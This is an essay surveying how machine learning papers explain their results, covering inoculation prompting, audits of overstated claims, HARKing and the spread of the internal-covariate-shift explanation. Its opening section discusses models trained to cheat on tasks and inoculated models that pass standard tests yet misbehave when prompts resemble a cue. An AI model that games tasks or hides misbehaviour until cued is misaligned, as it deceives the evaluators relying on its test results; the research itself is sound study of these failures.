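In an online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project recalled the original theory that the instruction to cheat keeps a model obedient, because cheating on request is not disobedience. The same person now thinks the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training does not strengthen a cheating persona.

Tan and colleagues propose something similar, that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising. The training loss for a token to which the model gives probability p is −log p. Its slope with respect to the token's raw score, from which the model computes p, is

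−(1 − p)

Suppose the training responses are in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model gives the first Spanish word a probability of 0.01. Training pushes that word's score up with a strength of 0.99. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 0.9, the push falls to 0.1. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so the push towards capitals stays strong. In the actual experiment, a model trained this way later answered in English, often in capitals.

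To test the account, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked about as well against Spanish as a direct instruction did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect against capitals. The experiment changed what the model expected while keeping the instruction's wording neutral, so the Bob result is good evidence that expectation matters.

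Kutasov and colleagues report the reverse effect. Training on well-behaved responses reduced misbehaviour more when they put an instruction to be ruthless in front of the responses. The instruction made good behaviour more surprising, so the formula predicts a stronger push towards it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with a small removable set of weights that produces the unwanted trait during training. This also works, even for traits that no prompt can bring out, so the model does not need to read a description of the trait or permission to show it.

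Other results fit the account less well. If it is right, instructions that bring out more of the unwanted behaviour before training should prevent more of it afterwards. Wichers and colleagues found this correlation in four cases, ranging from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, the Qwen model that learned to cheat, none of the instructions produced any cheating before training, but they still worked.

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) offers another mechanism for part of the effect. A model may learn to show a trait only when a fixed cue is present, whatever the cue means. Riché and Warncke, who had both worked on the paper by Tan and colleagues, re-ran seven set-ups, mostly with one seed per condition. In five, irrelevant instructions suppressed some of the traits. One instruction stated that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise. Irrelevant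 instructions had no such effect in the Spanish set-up.

Riché and Warncke also replaced the single inoculation instruction with thousands of rewordings. This often restored the wanted trait, which the fixed instruction had also suppressed, but the unwanted trait usually came back too. Rewording may weaken the fixed cue or make the instruction less effective, so the test does not fully separate the two mechanisms. They still think that the instruction's meaning is the main cause when the method succeeds.

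They point out another problem with instructions that describe everything in the training data. If the instruction already makes the whole response likely, p is close to 1 for every token and the model learns almost nothing, good or bad. This may explain some apparent successes.

The unwanted trait may also survive undetected. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that inoculated models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the inoculation instruction, sometimes even when the prompt meant the opposite. The problem shrank but did not disappear when the model had written its own training responses or when the responses included reasoning. The training had therefore tied at least some of the misbehaviour to a cue instead of preventing it, so a developer who relied on the standard tests could wrongly conclude that the trait was gone.

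## How often published claims go beyond their evidence

The cases so far show that authors can be wrong about why a method works, but they don't show how often this happens. No published audit appears to measure the share of methods papers that credit a gain to an untested mechanism. There are audits of claims about performance. *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?* (2018), a systematic review of papers from the conference now called NeurIPS, found that only 3 per cent of the eligible papers used a formal hypothesis test to compare a new algorithm with a suitable baseline. The nearest measurements for claims about mechanisms come from interpretability, the study of how trained models work inside.

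### Why famous failures cannot give a rate

The batch normalization, PPO and other cases are known because researchers checked the original explanations. Researchers are more likely to check an explanation they already doubt, and a refutation is easier to publish than a confirmation.

Published rechecks can overstate how often explanations are wrong. Suppose that 1,000 papers each explain a gain and that 100 of the explanations are wrong. Researchers recheck 10 per cent of the wrong ones, because something about them looks suspicious, and 1 per cent of the correct ones, which gives 10 wrong explanations and 9 correct ones. If they publish all 10 refutations but only 3 of the confirmations, 77 per cent of the published rechecks are failures, although the true rate is 10 per cent. Published rechecks could also understate the rate, because famous papers attract careful readers before and after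 publication, and explanations in obscure papers may be worse.

Lipton and Steinhardt's complaint about missing ablations has the same limit. They supported it with examples they chose, and also cited several papers with good ablations. Their examples show that both kinds of paper exist, but not how common either is.

An untested explanation may still be correct. Auditors can count untested explanations by reading papers, but they would need new experiments to count the wrong ones.

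### Wording that is stronger than the method

The closest measurement is a pilot study by Joshi and colleagues, part of their 2026 paper on causal claims about language models. It covers 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers from 2021 to 2026. Coders rated both the evidence and the wording of each claim as 1 for an association, 2 for an intervention or 3 for a counterfactual. They then computed

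gap = max(0, wording − evidence)

Suppose researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and it correctly predicts whether a text is positive or negative 92 per cent of the time. Under the coding instructions, this evidence scores 1 because the researchers only observed the model. The evidence would score 2 if they had disabled part of the model and observed how its performance changed.

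| What the researchers did | What they wrote | Evidence | Wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained a probe | Sentiment is decodable from layer 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Trained a probe | The model encodes sentiment in layer 12 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Disabled attention heads | Ablating these heads degrades performance | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Disabled attention heads | These heads perform the task | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 99 had a gap (53.5 per cent; 95 per cent confidence interval about 44 to 63). The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so a shortage of space does not explain the gaps. In 12 of the 99 claims, the gap depended only on a conventional verb or on the word "the", as in "the circuit", which may be just a name. Counting those 12 as having no gap lowers the rate to 47.0 per cent.

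The result depends heavily on which model does the coding. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main coding, with some human oversight. Seven language models, including Opus again, then coded all the claims from one fixed set of instructions. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34 per cent for DeepSeek V3 to 66 per cent for Mistral Large, with Opus at 42 per cent this time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement about the strength of the wording was 0.56, below the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from which papers were sampled, not the disagreement between models, and the sample was not random.

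The paper is also inconsistent about "encodes". Its coding instructions give the verb a 3, but its checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, which would score 1. By the checklist, the second row of the table has no gap. Joshi and colleagues name "encodes" as a common source of gaps, so the choice of score could change the overall rate considerably.

Joshi and colleagues ignore hedging when they score claims, so a claim that a layer "may encode" sentiment gets the same score as a claim that it does. They chose this rule to measure what a hurried reader might take away, regardless of what the authors meant. They warn against citing the rate as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. In one paper from their calibration set, the authors claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm. The methods didn't support a claim that strong, but several groups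 have since replicated the paper's findings.

The scheme would miss a typical fault in papers that propose new methods, because it treats "mediates" as an intervention-level claim. If authors removed component A and wrote that lower redundancy mediates the gain, their paper would show no gap between claim and evidence, even if they had never measured redundancy.

### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

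A strong causal claim is easier to judge if researchers state its identification assumptions, the conditions that must be true for the claim to follow from the evidence. For example, researchers may copy internal activity from one run of a model into another and see the output change. If they conclude that the model normally produces the behaviour through that activity, they assume that the copying did not activate a route the model does not normally use.

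Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section stating the identification assumptions behind its causal claims. Six discussed some of these assumptions in passing. None included a test that could have shown an assumption to be false, although three partly examined how sensitive their conclusions were. Five treated a measure of how well their account fitted the model as if it established the cause, and three more did so in part.

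Lin and Liu picked the ten papers by hand, and one person coded them. Lin and Liu say the sample cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is. Even in a random sample, finding no such section in ten papers would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 26 per cent.

Their larger audit, of 30 papers, adds little on this point. Two coders again found no dedicated section, but they read only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, so they could not have seen one in the main text. They also found that 19 or 26 papers offered a measure of fit in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. The coders' agreement on whether a paper at least partly disclosed its assumptions was only 0.26, where 0 is again chance. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but it could equally mean that an abstract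 is too short to settle the question.

### Explanations checked against the full paper

For *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, a study of how language models revise academic prose, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers written before ChatGPT. When the instructions mentioned a reviewer's likely concerns, OpenAI's GPT-6-astra retracted some of the original claims. Two doctoral students read the full papers to judge whether the retractions were justified. They examined 46 claims that an automated coder had marked as retracted and 12 that the model had kept or softened.

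The students classed a claim as an interpretation if it explained a result but the paper's evidence neither supported nor refuted the explanation. They agreed that the model had changed 48 of the 58 claims. Both classed 20 of these as overstated or contradicted, 4 as supported and 15 as interpretations. In one case, the paper attributed a result to input length without separating length from other differences between its datasets. An audit of methods papers would need to count untested explanations like this one.

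The 15 interpretations make up 3 per cent of the 482 claims in the 77 paragraphs, so at least that share were explanations that the results did not settle. The true share may be higher, because the students did not examine 424 of the claims. It cannot be estimated from the claims they did examine, because a model had singled out most of those. The share among explanations alone must be higher than among all 482 claims, which also include claims of novelty and plain reports of results.

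Liao and colleagues also tried to automate the check by having a language model label all 482 claims using a sheet that listed each paper's methods and results. Two other students then labelled 40 of the claims. They agreed with 9 of the model's 12 "supported" labels and none of its 12 "overstated" labels, so Liao and colleagues drew no conclusions from the model's labels. A model with access to the full papers might do better, but the failure shows why people need to check automated labels separately for each category.

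### Overstatement at a larger scale

In *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), eight language models scored 10,641 claims from 872 ICLR and NeurIPS papers, from 0 for a claim that matches its evidence to 1 for a clear overstatement. The models scored each claim against passages, tables and figures from the same paper, and then again with the peer reviews included. Including the reviews raised the scores slightly, by 0.028 on average.

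Two people rated 30 of the claims, and their agreement with the models was 0.62, which is respectable for such a subjective judgement but is based on very few claims. The sample includes only papers whose reviewers all gave the same overall score. James and colleagues built the scores to train an automatic detector and did not use them to calculate what share of claims are overstated. That share would depend on the cutoff they chose between 0 and 1.

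The score also changes with wording alone. James and colleagues wrote several versions of a claim from one paper and kept the evidence fixed. A version that said "we formally prove" scored 0.85, and a cautious one that began "our observations suggest" scored 0.1. Authors could therefore lower their scores without running new experiments, and writing assistants may do this for them. When Liao and colleagues asked GPT-6-astra to make paragraphs hold up under peer review, it softened 38 per cent of the authors' claims and retracted another 8 per cent. An audit of wording would then record fewer overstatements, even though the authors had not tested their explanations any better.

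*Peerify* concerns claims made by reviewers, so its evidence is only indirect, but it shows a further problem with such audits. Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) had 800 of these claims labelled twice, once from the discussion between authors and reviewers and once from the manuscript. Each time, two language models labelled the claims and a person settled their disagreements.

| Label | From the discussion | From the manuscript |
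|---|---|---|
| Supported | 217 | 207 |
| Partially supported | 310 | 93 |
| Not supported | 189 | 141 |
| Not determined | 84 | 359 |

The share of claims labelled fully supported was almost the same in both sets of labels, at 27 and 26 per cent. But the two labels matched for only 175 of the 800 claims, compared with about 163 expected by chance, given how often each label occurs. So two audits could report nearly the same rate while disagreeing about which claims are fully supported.

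### What reviewers ask for

Reviewers' requests for ablations show where they think a paper lacks evidence. *AblationBench* draws on about 22,800 papers submitted to ICLR between 2023 and 2025, of which 48 per cent had at least one review that mentioned ablations. GPT-4o then searched for reviews that asked for a specific missing ablation and found them for 5,960 papers, or about 26 per cent. In a sample of 50 of these papers, authors accepted the request as valid in 41 cases and added the ablation during the review or in a later version.

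The true share of papers with an important missing ablation could be higher, because reviewers overlook things and the search found only reviews containing the letters "ablat". It could be lower, because a reviewer can ask for an experiment that matters little, and authors who want their paper accepted have good reason to comply. Such requests do not seem to have decided whether a paper was accepted, since ICLR accepted 31 per cent of the 5,960 papers, the same as its overall rate.

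These figures mostly concern the component claim. *AblationBench* does not count how often reviewers ask for a test of the explanation itself.

### Rates from neighbouring fields

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, which aims to make models' decisions understandable to people, tested their explanations on people. That is 0.7 per cent, but the true share may be higher, because the researchers searched titles and abstracts for signs of human evaluation and read only the papers that the search returned. Of the 237 relevant papers they found this way, 128 had run such a test, or 54 per cent.

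The lower figure is correct only if no paper outside those 237 tested an explanation on people. The search used terms such as "human evaluation" and "user test" but not "user study", a common name for the same thing, so it probably missed many such papers. An earlier survey of 300 conference papers, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five evaluated their methods with users.

It is easier to check whether a paper reports a test than whether the test was any good. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) used a language model to classify interpretability papers from six recent conferences. On average, 56 per cent claimed to have run experiments on whether their explanations were faithful to the model. The classification did not cover whether those experiments could have contradicted the authors' explanations.

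Health researchers have audited causal language on a much larger scale. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) applied a trained classifier to the conclusions of 81,132 abstracts and found a causal claim in 31.0 per cent. Other health audits, collected in *The Causal Revolution Needs Scientific Pragmatism* (2024), found causal or overly strong language in 31 to 53 per cent of their samples, though the samples and definitions differed. Overclaiming is easier to spot in observational studies because they have no intervention, so a causal verb in the conclusion is itself a warning sign. An ablation is an experiment, so a coder has to work out what it tested.

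### An audit that could answer the question

Auditors could randomly sample papers that report a gain from a new component, drawing from a complete list such as everything one conference accepted in a year. Coders would read each paper, including its appendices, and copy out every explanation of why a component helps. They would record whether the paper presents each explanation as a finding or a guess, and whether it reports an experiment whose result could have counted against that explanation. Three of the earlier cases show how this might work.

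| Explanation | What the authors did | Could the result have refuted it? |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization helps by reducing internal covariate shift | Plotted the inputs to one unit with and without it | Partly: the plot could have shown no reduction, but not that the reduction was irrelevant |
| Clipping stabilizes PPO by keeping updates small | Removed clipping and compared scores | No: a lower score fits any account of why clipping helps |
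| Random rewards help Qwen by making it reason in code more often | Encouraged code directly, and withheld rewards from answers that used it | Yes |

*Auditing Discovery Claims* (2026) describes a test that refuted an explanation. The researchers found a property that differed between the two groups they were comparing and predicted the outcome within one of them. Both relationships were statistically significant, and many authors would have named the property as the mechanism. The researchers instead pushed the system towards that property and measured the outcome again, under a rule they had fixed in advance. The outcome barely changed, from 0.108 to 0.107. A second plausible candidate had exactly zero effect.

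At least two people should code each claim independently, without knowing whether anyone has since refuted it. The auditors should also publish the list of papers and their reason for each decision, as Lin and Liu did for their ten papers, so that others can challenge the judgements. Joshi and colleagues kept their list private to avoid singling out authors, which makes their coding harder to check.

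If coders judge one randomly chosen explanation per paper, the number of papers needed for a 95 per cent confidence interval of plus or minus d is at most about

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / d²

An interval of plus or minus 10 percentage points takes about 96 papers, and plus or minus 5 points takes about 384. Reading that many papers closely, twice, is a lot of work. A language model could code a larger sample if people also coded a random part of it to measure the model's errors. Suppose that the model flags a share a of the explanations that really are untested and wrongly flags a share b of the tested ones. If it flags a share q overall, the true share of untested explanations is

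p = (q − b) / (a − b)

For instance, if a is 0.9, b is 0.2 and the model flags 48 per cent of explanations, the corrected figure is 40 per cent. The correction becomes unreliable when a and b are close, because the model's flags then carry almost no information.

An audit of post hoc explanations of ablation results would give the share that authors never tested. To estimate how many of those are wrong, researchers would have to run the missing experiments for a random sample of them, including explanations that nobody doubts.

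## Is an explanation weaker for coming after the result?

An audit like this would record whether anyone had tested an explanation, but many critics object that the authors thought of it only after seeing the result. The psychologist Norbert Kerr named one form of this practice in *HARKing* (1998), short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", and defined it as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if one had held it beforehand. Authors who openly say that they thought of an explanation afterwards are therefore not HARKing.

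*HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) describes how post hoc explanations arise in machine learning. Graduate students change a network's design and settings by trial and error, without a firm hypothesis, and keep whatever raises the score, a practice jokingly called "grad student descent" after gradient descent. Once they have a publishable result, "an explanation is forged", and the finished paper reads as if theory had led to the method. Gencoglu and colleagues wrote as insiders and did not measure how often this happens.

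Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, also apply the term HARKing to trying many ideas on a benchmark and publishing only the most promising. This selection can inflate the reported gain even if nobody explains the result, just as reporting the best of ten runs can. An explanation can then make the error last longer. Kerr warned that HARKing turns false positives into theories that are hard to get rid of.

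The case against explanations that come after the result has three premises:

1. The authors built the explanation to fit the result, so the result never put it at risk.
2. Many other explanations would fit the same result equally well.
3. Readers cannot see how many explanations and experiments the authors tried and dropped.

If all of this is right, the result gives readers little reason to prefer the published explanation to any other.

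### Explanations built to fit

A result can support a hypothesis that someone designed to fit it, though some philosophers have denied this. Ronald Giere argued that such a result had no chance of refuting the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives Deborah Mayo's counterexample. Someone averages the test scores of a class and then states that the class mean is that number. The statement would have matched the scores whatever they were, because the person calculated it from them. But it could not have matched them if it were false, so the scores support it as strongly as possible.

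If a paper reports that removing component A lowers the score by 2 points, the ablation data support that claim even though it was written after the result. The claim that A works by reducing redundancy is weaker, because the score could have dropped by 2 points for other reasons. This mechanism claim would be just as weak if the authors had proposed it before running the ablation.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this precise. Suppose that exactly one of five explanations is right and that each starts with a probability of 0.2. All five predict the gain with the same probability g. After the gain, the probability of the first explanation is

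0.2g / (5 × 0.2g) = 0.2

The gain has not changed it. Now suppose the authors run a further test, which the first explanation would pass with probability 0.9 if it were right. If one of the others were right, the first would still pass with probability 0.2. After a pass, its probability is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.34 ≈ 0.53

| | First explanation | Each of the other four |
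|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After the gain | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| If the first explanation passes the test | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| If it fails the test | 0.03 | 0.24 |

The calculation does not depend on when anyone thought of the first explanation. Internal covariate shift may well have come before the results for batch normalization, and it correctly predicted faster training, but its rivals would have predicted that too. Gorbatovski and colleagues thought of their explanation for the weakness of pointwise losses after seeing the scores, but they then tested it, and it is better supported because of that test.

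The example makes the generous assumption that the right explanation is on the list. If there is an even chance that the right explanation is one nobody has thought of, each of the five starts with a probability of 0.1. Passing the same test then raises the first explanation's probability only to 0.33, assuming that it would also pass with probability 0.2 if the unknown explanation were right.

### Prediction as a clue

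Philosophers say that a hypothesis accommodates a result if someone designed it to fit, and predicts the result if it fits without having been designed to. They have argued since the nineteenth century about whether prediction supports a hypothesis more than accommodation does. The economist John Maynard Keynes thought prediction had no special value. In his view, people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that reason makes the hypothesis stronger.

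A more popular view today is that successful prediction is useful as a sign of something else, such as a reliable method. The philosopher Patrick Maher imagined two people forecasting coin tosses. One watches 99 tosses, recites the results, and predicts that the next will be heads. The other writes down all 100 results in advance, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both predict heads for the last toss, but the second person is far more believable, because 99 correct predictions are strong evidence that the person's method works.

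This gives some credit to researchers who correctly predict that a new component will help. But one success is much weaker evidence than 99 successes, and it may show only that the researchers are good at guessing what works. Ioffe and Szegedy clearly had good judgement about how to train networks, but their explanation failed later tests.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the difference between prediction and accommodation to overfitting, which means fitting chance features of a particular dataset. They suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. Explanations of ablation tables can easily overfit. If a component adds 2 points on one dataset, adds 0.3 on another and lowers the score by 0.2 on a third, authors may explain all three changes even if the last two are only noise from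 the random seeds. Machine learning researchers routinely test models on held-out data, and they could test an explanation in the same way, on new seeds and datasets.

Explaining a result after seeing it (accommodation) can even have an advantage over predicting it. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that nobody can have faked data to support a hypothesis that did not yet exist. The same reasoning applies to milder faults than fraud. Authors with no explanation in mind have no motive to keep adjusting an ablation until it supports one, as authors already committed to a mechanism may do. Dellsén accepts that prediction can have other advantages.

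If the timing of an explanation is a clue in any of these ways, hiding it deprives readers of evidence. *State of the field*, a survey of this debate, considers a scientist who falsely claims to have predicted a result. People see this as a serious deception, and a natural reason is that she is pretending to have better support for her explanation than she has. That reason makes sense only if an explanation gets less support from a result it was made to fit than from one it predicted.

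### Judging an explanation on its content

Kerr listed twelve possible harms of HARKing, and Rubin (2022) disputes all of them in *The Costs of HARKing*. His main reply is that readers can judge a hypothesis without knowing when the researchers thought of it. In his example, a researcher finds that students who eat an apple every day for a week are in a better mood than a control group, and only then looks for a reason. According to existing theory, vitamin C improves mood, and apples are rich in vitamin C. The researcher then writes the paper as if the hypothesis that apples improve mood had come first. Readers can still use the earlier work alone to estimate how plausible the hypothesis was, and then raise their estimate because of the new result.

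Kerr had considered this approach but doubted that people who know a result can reconstruct what they would have believed without it. Rubin answers that hindsight may affect researchers' private beliefs, but anyone can check the reasoning they publish.

Rubin's reply defends the hypothesis that apples improve mood, the equivalent of a component claim, well. It is a much weaker defense of the proposed mechanism, vitamin C, because the sugar in the apples or the small pleasure of a daily snack would explain the result equally well. To separate these explanations, the researcher could give some students vitamin C tablets and others a placebo.

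Readers of machine learning papers also have less earlier theory to rely on. Bell and Kampman note that findings about simple networks rarely carry over to the complex ones in use. A reader may have little basis for judging how plausible the redundancy explanation was before the ablation.

*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (Rubin, 2024) disputes the belief that HARKing and similar practices produce extra false positives. The chance of at least one false positive rises with the number of tests, as in the comparison of 19 loss functions with DPO, but Rubin argues that this combined chance matters only for a claim about all the tests together. On his view, a claim that rests on a single test keeps that test's own error rate, however many others the researchers ran.

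Even if that is correct, an explanation can still be wrong. Rubin separates statistical errors, which come from random sampling, from theoretical errors, such as misreading what a real effect means. He accepts that selective reporting can increase theoretical errors. A wrong explanation of a real 2-point drop is a theoretical error, and a low false positive rate does not prevent it.

Selective reporting also weakens a test that would otherwise have been informative. Suppose that the authors in the earlier example ran five independent tests like the one described and reported only one that the first explanation passed. A wrong explanation would pass at least one of the five with probability

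1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

and the right one almost certainly would. A reader who knew about all five tests, but not the other results, should put the first explanation at about 0.27. A reader who thought there had been only one would put it at 0.53.

Rubin (2020) argues in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?* that readers do not need a record of the original plan if researchers give clear reasons for their hypotheses, publish their data and code, and show that their conclusions hold under other reasonable analyses. These steps would deal with unreported tests if researchers also released the ones that failed.

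### Choosing ideas after seeing the data

Chen (2025), in *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing*, goes further and argues that researchers should often look at the data first. In this economic model, each idea has a true quality μ, and researchers observe only a noisy measurement of it:

μ̂ = μ + ε

Researchers who theorize first pick any idea that their theory allows, while those who look at the results first pick the allowed idea that measured best and then write a theory to support it. Suppose there are 100 allowed ideas, and that quality and measurement noise both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the idea that measures best will have a measured quality of about 3.5 and a true quality of about 1.8. The measurement is badly inflated, but the idea is still much better than one picked at random, which would average 0.

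Theorizing first has a benefit too, because it exposes bad theories. Researchers can rarely use a poor theory to predict which idea will work, but they can easily use one to explain a success afterwards. Chen calls this benefit "Darwinian learning" and the benefit of seeing the data "statistical learning". In one version of the model, half of the theories are useless and the data are noisy. If the good theories rule out the worst 98 per cent of ideas in advance, looking at the data first makes published ideas 30 per cent worse. The two approaches do equally well when good theories rule out 75 per cent, and looking first does better when they rule out less. More informative data also favour looking first.

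The model is a good defence of how machine learning researchers choose components. Their theories rule out little in advance, experiments are plentiful, and an engineer may care more about finding a method that works than about getting an unbiased estimate of how well it works. Chen gives the tuning of language models on common benchmarks as an example.

The defence is much weaker for explanations of a gain. Looking at the data helps only if better ideas tend to produce better measurements. In the Bayesian example, all five explanations fit the gain equally well, so choosing the best fit after seeing the gain is no better than choosing at random. Chen also warns that the analysis is irrelevant if nobody eventually tests the theories on new data.

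Lipton and Steinhardt report that critics of their paper argued that a fast, untidy literature may progress sooner than a slow, careful one. Early publication lets other groups test an idea, but they are more likely to do so if they can tell that nobody has tested it yet. Lipton and Steinhardt accept that speculation is useful for sharing intuitions that are not ready for a strict test. They also admit that one of them had presented speculation as explanation in earlier papers out of reluctance to call a core part of the argument speculative, not to publish faster. As a better model, they praise a guide to training neural networks that presents its advice as a starting point for readers to challenge.

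### Narrow and broad explanations

Some explanations written after the fact are much easier to test than others. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) distinguish narrow ad hoc hypotheses, which fit only the observation that prompted them, from broad explanatory theories about how networks behave in general.

Jeffares and van der Schaar made up a narrow explanation for two well-known puzzles to show how easily such an explanation can fit the results. In double descent, a network's test error falls, rises and then falls again as its number of parameters increases. In grokking, a network gets every training example right early on but does well on new examples only much later. They rounded the networks' parameters and counted the prime numbers among them, and the count tracked test performance in both cases. This let them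 suggest, as a joke, that training favours primes because of hidden arithmetic symmetries in the data. The pattern was real, but a method that controlled the number of primes in a network would almost certainly be useless.

A broad theory, in their sense, is one that researchers can revise when a puzzle contradicts it. Double descent attracted interest because it seemed to conflict with the standard view that making a model more complex eventually makes its predictions worse. Correcting that view would affect decisions about many other models.

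Jeffares and van der Schaar mainly study puzzles that seldom arise in practice, and they rank explanations by usefulness, which they admit is partly subjective. Their distinction still applies to ablations. "A helps because it suits this network" is narrow because it predicts nothing beyond the drop that the ablation already showed. "A helps because it reduces redundancy" implies that other ways of reducing redundancy should help too, and that A should do little in a network without redundancy.

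A broad explanation has implications for experiments beyond those in the original paper. Internal covariate shift implied that unstable layer inputs should slow training in networks other than Inception, so Santurkar and colleagues could test it on VGG. Breadth does not make an explanation more likely to be true, and a narrow one may be correct within its limits.

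## How explanations spread and what they change

Other researchers can test a broad explanation or simply repeat it. Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation that batch normalization works by reducing internal covariate shift spread for more than three years before Santurkar and colleagues published experiments that contradicted it.

### How internal covariate shift became common knowledge

About three months after Ioffe and Szegedy released their paper in February 2015, Noh, Hong and Han released *Learning Deconvolution Network for Semantic Segmentation* (2015), which describes a network that labels every pixel of a photograph. They called it "well-known" that internal covariate shift makes deep networks very hard to train. Lipton and Steinhardt quote this sentence as an example of speculation repeated as fact. Noh and colleagues' own network trained poorly without batch normalization, which is evidence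 that the component helps but doesn't show why. They took the explanation from the paper they cited, by Ioffe and Szegedy.

The new term also crowded out an older one, "covariate shift." In statistics, this means that the inputs to a system change while the relationship between inputs and correct answers stays the same. For instance, a hospital's patients might get older while a given scan still indicates the same disease. Lipton and Steinhardt report that by 2018, a Google Scholar search for "covariate shift" listed the batch normalization paper first. Most papers that cite it probably do so because they use the method, so the method's popularity helped make the explanation prominent.

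Recent textbooks are more careful. In *Dive into Deep Learning*, Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021) object that the drift inside a network is not covariate shift as usually defined, and that the explanation is too vague to settle why the method works. They also recount a 2017 speech in which Ali Rahimi used internal covariate shift to argue that deep learning resembled alchemy. Lipton also co-wrote the 2018 critique, so the book is not independent evidence that opinion has changed. Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023) is better evidence. It describes the mechanism as poorly understood and cites the experiment in which Santurkar and colleagues added noise to a normalized network.

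Bishop and Bishop's *Deep Learning* (2024) also reports that later work counted against internal covariate shift, but gives a smoother loss landscape as the likely reason for the improvement. Santurkar and colleagues had proposed this replacement explanation. The textbook does not mention that Cohen and colleagues had called it into question three years before the book came out.

It is hard to say how many researchers still believe the original explanation. Zhang and colleagues put the paper's citations in the tens of thousands, but that figure includes papers that only use the method and papers that reject the explanation. No published count appears to separate them. The designers of the Derf curve, however, still appealed to the explanation in 2025.

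In *How Citation Distortions Create Unfounded Authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg mapped 242 papers and 675 citations concerning one belief about the cause of a muscle disease. Authors mostly cited the studies that supported the belief and neglected those that weakened it. Many papers that repeated the belief had no data of their own on it, and some cited a hypothesis as established fact. It would help to map the batch normalization literature in the same way, by reading the sentence around each citation and recording whether it endorses, questions or ignores the explanation.

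### What might reward an untested explanation

Lipton and Steinhardt suggest several reasons why authors publish untested explanations, all of which they label as speculation. One is complacency. Rapid progress has encouraged the attitude that "strong results excuse weak arguments", so authors with a high score may feel free to explain it however they like. Reviewers may also feel they have to accept such a paper, since conferences typically review each paper in a single round and the authors may submit a rejected paper elsewhere without fixing the fault.

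The field's rapid growth since about 2012 may have made this worse. Conferences have more submissions per reviewer, and a smaller share of reviewers are experienced. Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that inexperienced reviewers are more likely to demand a novel design and to be impressed by irrelevant theorems, while overworked experienced reviewers fall back on checklists. Lipton recalls that when he was a student, a postdoctoral researcher told him a paper needed more equations. The researcher was describing what convinces reviewers, not recommending the practice.

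Money and publicity could add to the pressure. In Lipton's experience, press coverage of a start-up's research sometimes attracts investors, who have occasionally funded a company based on a single paper. A simple explanation of why a method works is easier to report than an ablation table.

All of this is plausible, but there is little direct evidence. In the ICLR data from *AblationBench*, papers whose reviewers asked for a missing ablation were accepted at the usual rate. That fits the idea that reviewers let strong results through, but it fits equally well if most of the requests were minor or if authors ran the experiments in time. Incentives also may not be the main cause. Ioffe and Szegedy designed their method around internal covariate shift and presumably believed in it.

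Lipton and Steinhardt propose changing the incentives by having reviewers ask whether they would have accepted the paper if its authors had done a worse job. Suppose one group reports a simple idea that raises the score, along with two ideas that failed. Another group combines all three ideas, runs no ablation and reports the same gain. The second group's paper looks more inventive, even though that group learned less.

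### Explaining a finding makes it harder to give up

Authors may also become attached to an explanation just by producing it. The psychologists Anderson, Lepper and Ross studied this in *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980). They gave people two case histories of firefighters. For some participants, the cases suggested that risk-takers make better firefighters, and for others that they make worse ones. Either pattern is easy to explain, since a risk-taker might act more boldly in a rescue or might put the crew in danger.

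The researchers asked some participants to write down an explanation. They later told participants that the case histories were invented, then asked what they believed about real firefighters. Those who had read opposite cases still tended to hold opposite beliefs, although neither group had any evidence left for them. Writing an explanation made the belief more persistent, probably because the explanation seems to support the belief by itself. Someone who has worked out why bold firefighters should do well still has that argument after learning that the cases were invented.

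The closest parallel in machine learning is a gain that disappears after researchers have explained it. If a recurrent highway network's advantage over an LSTM vanishes when both models are tuned equally, the argument for deeper transitions remains just as persuasive as before. Batch normalization is a less exact parallel because its benefit is real, which may have made the explanation for it even easier to keep.

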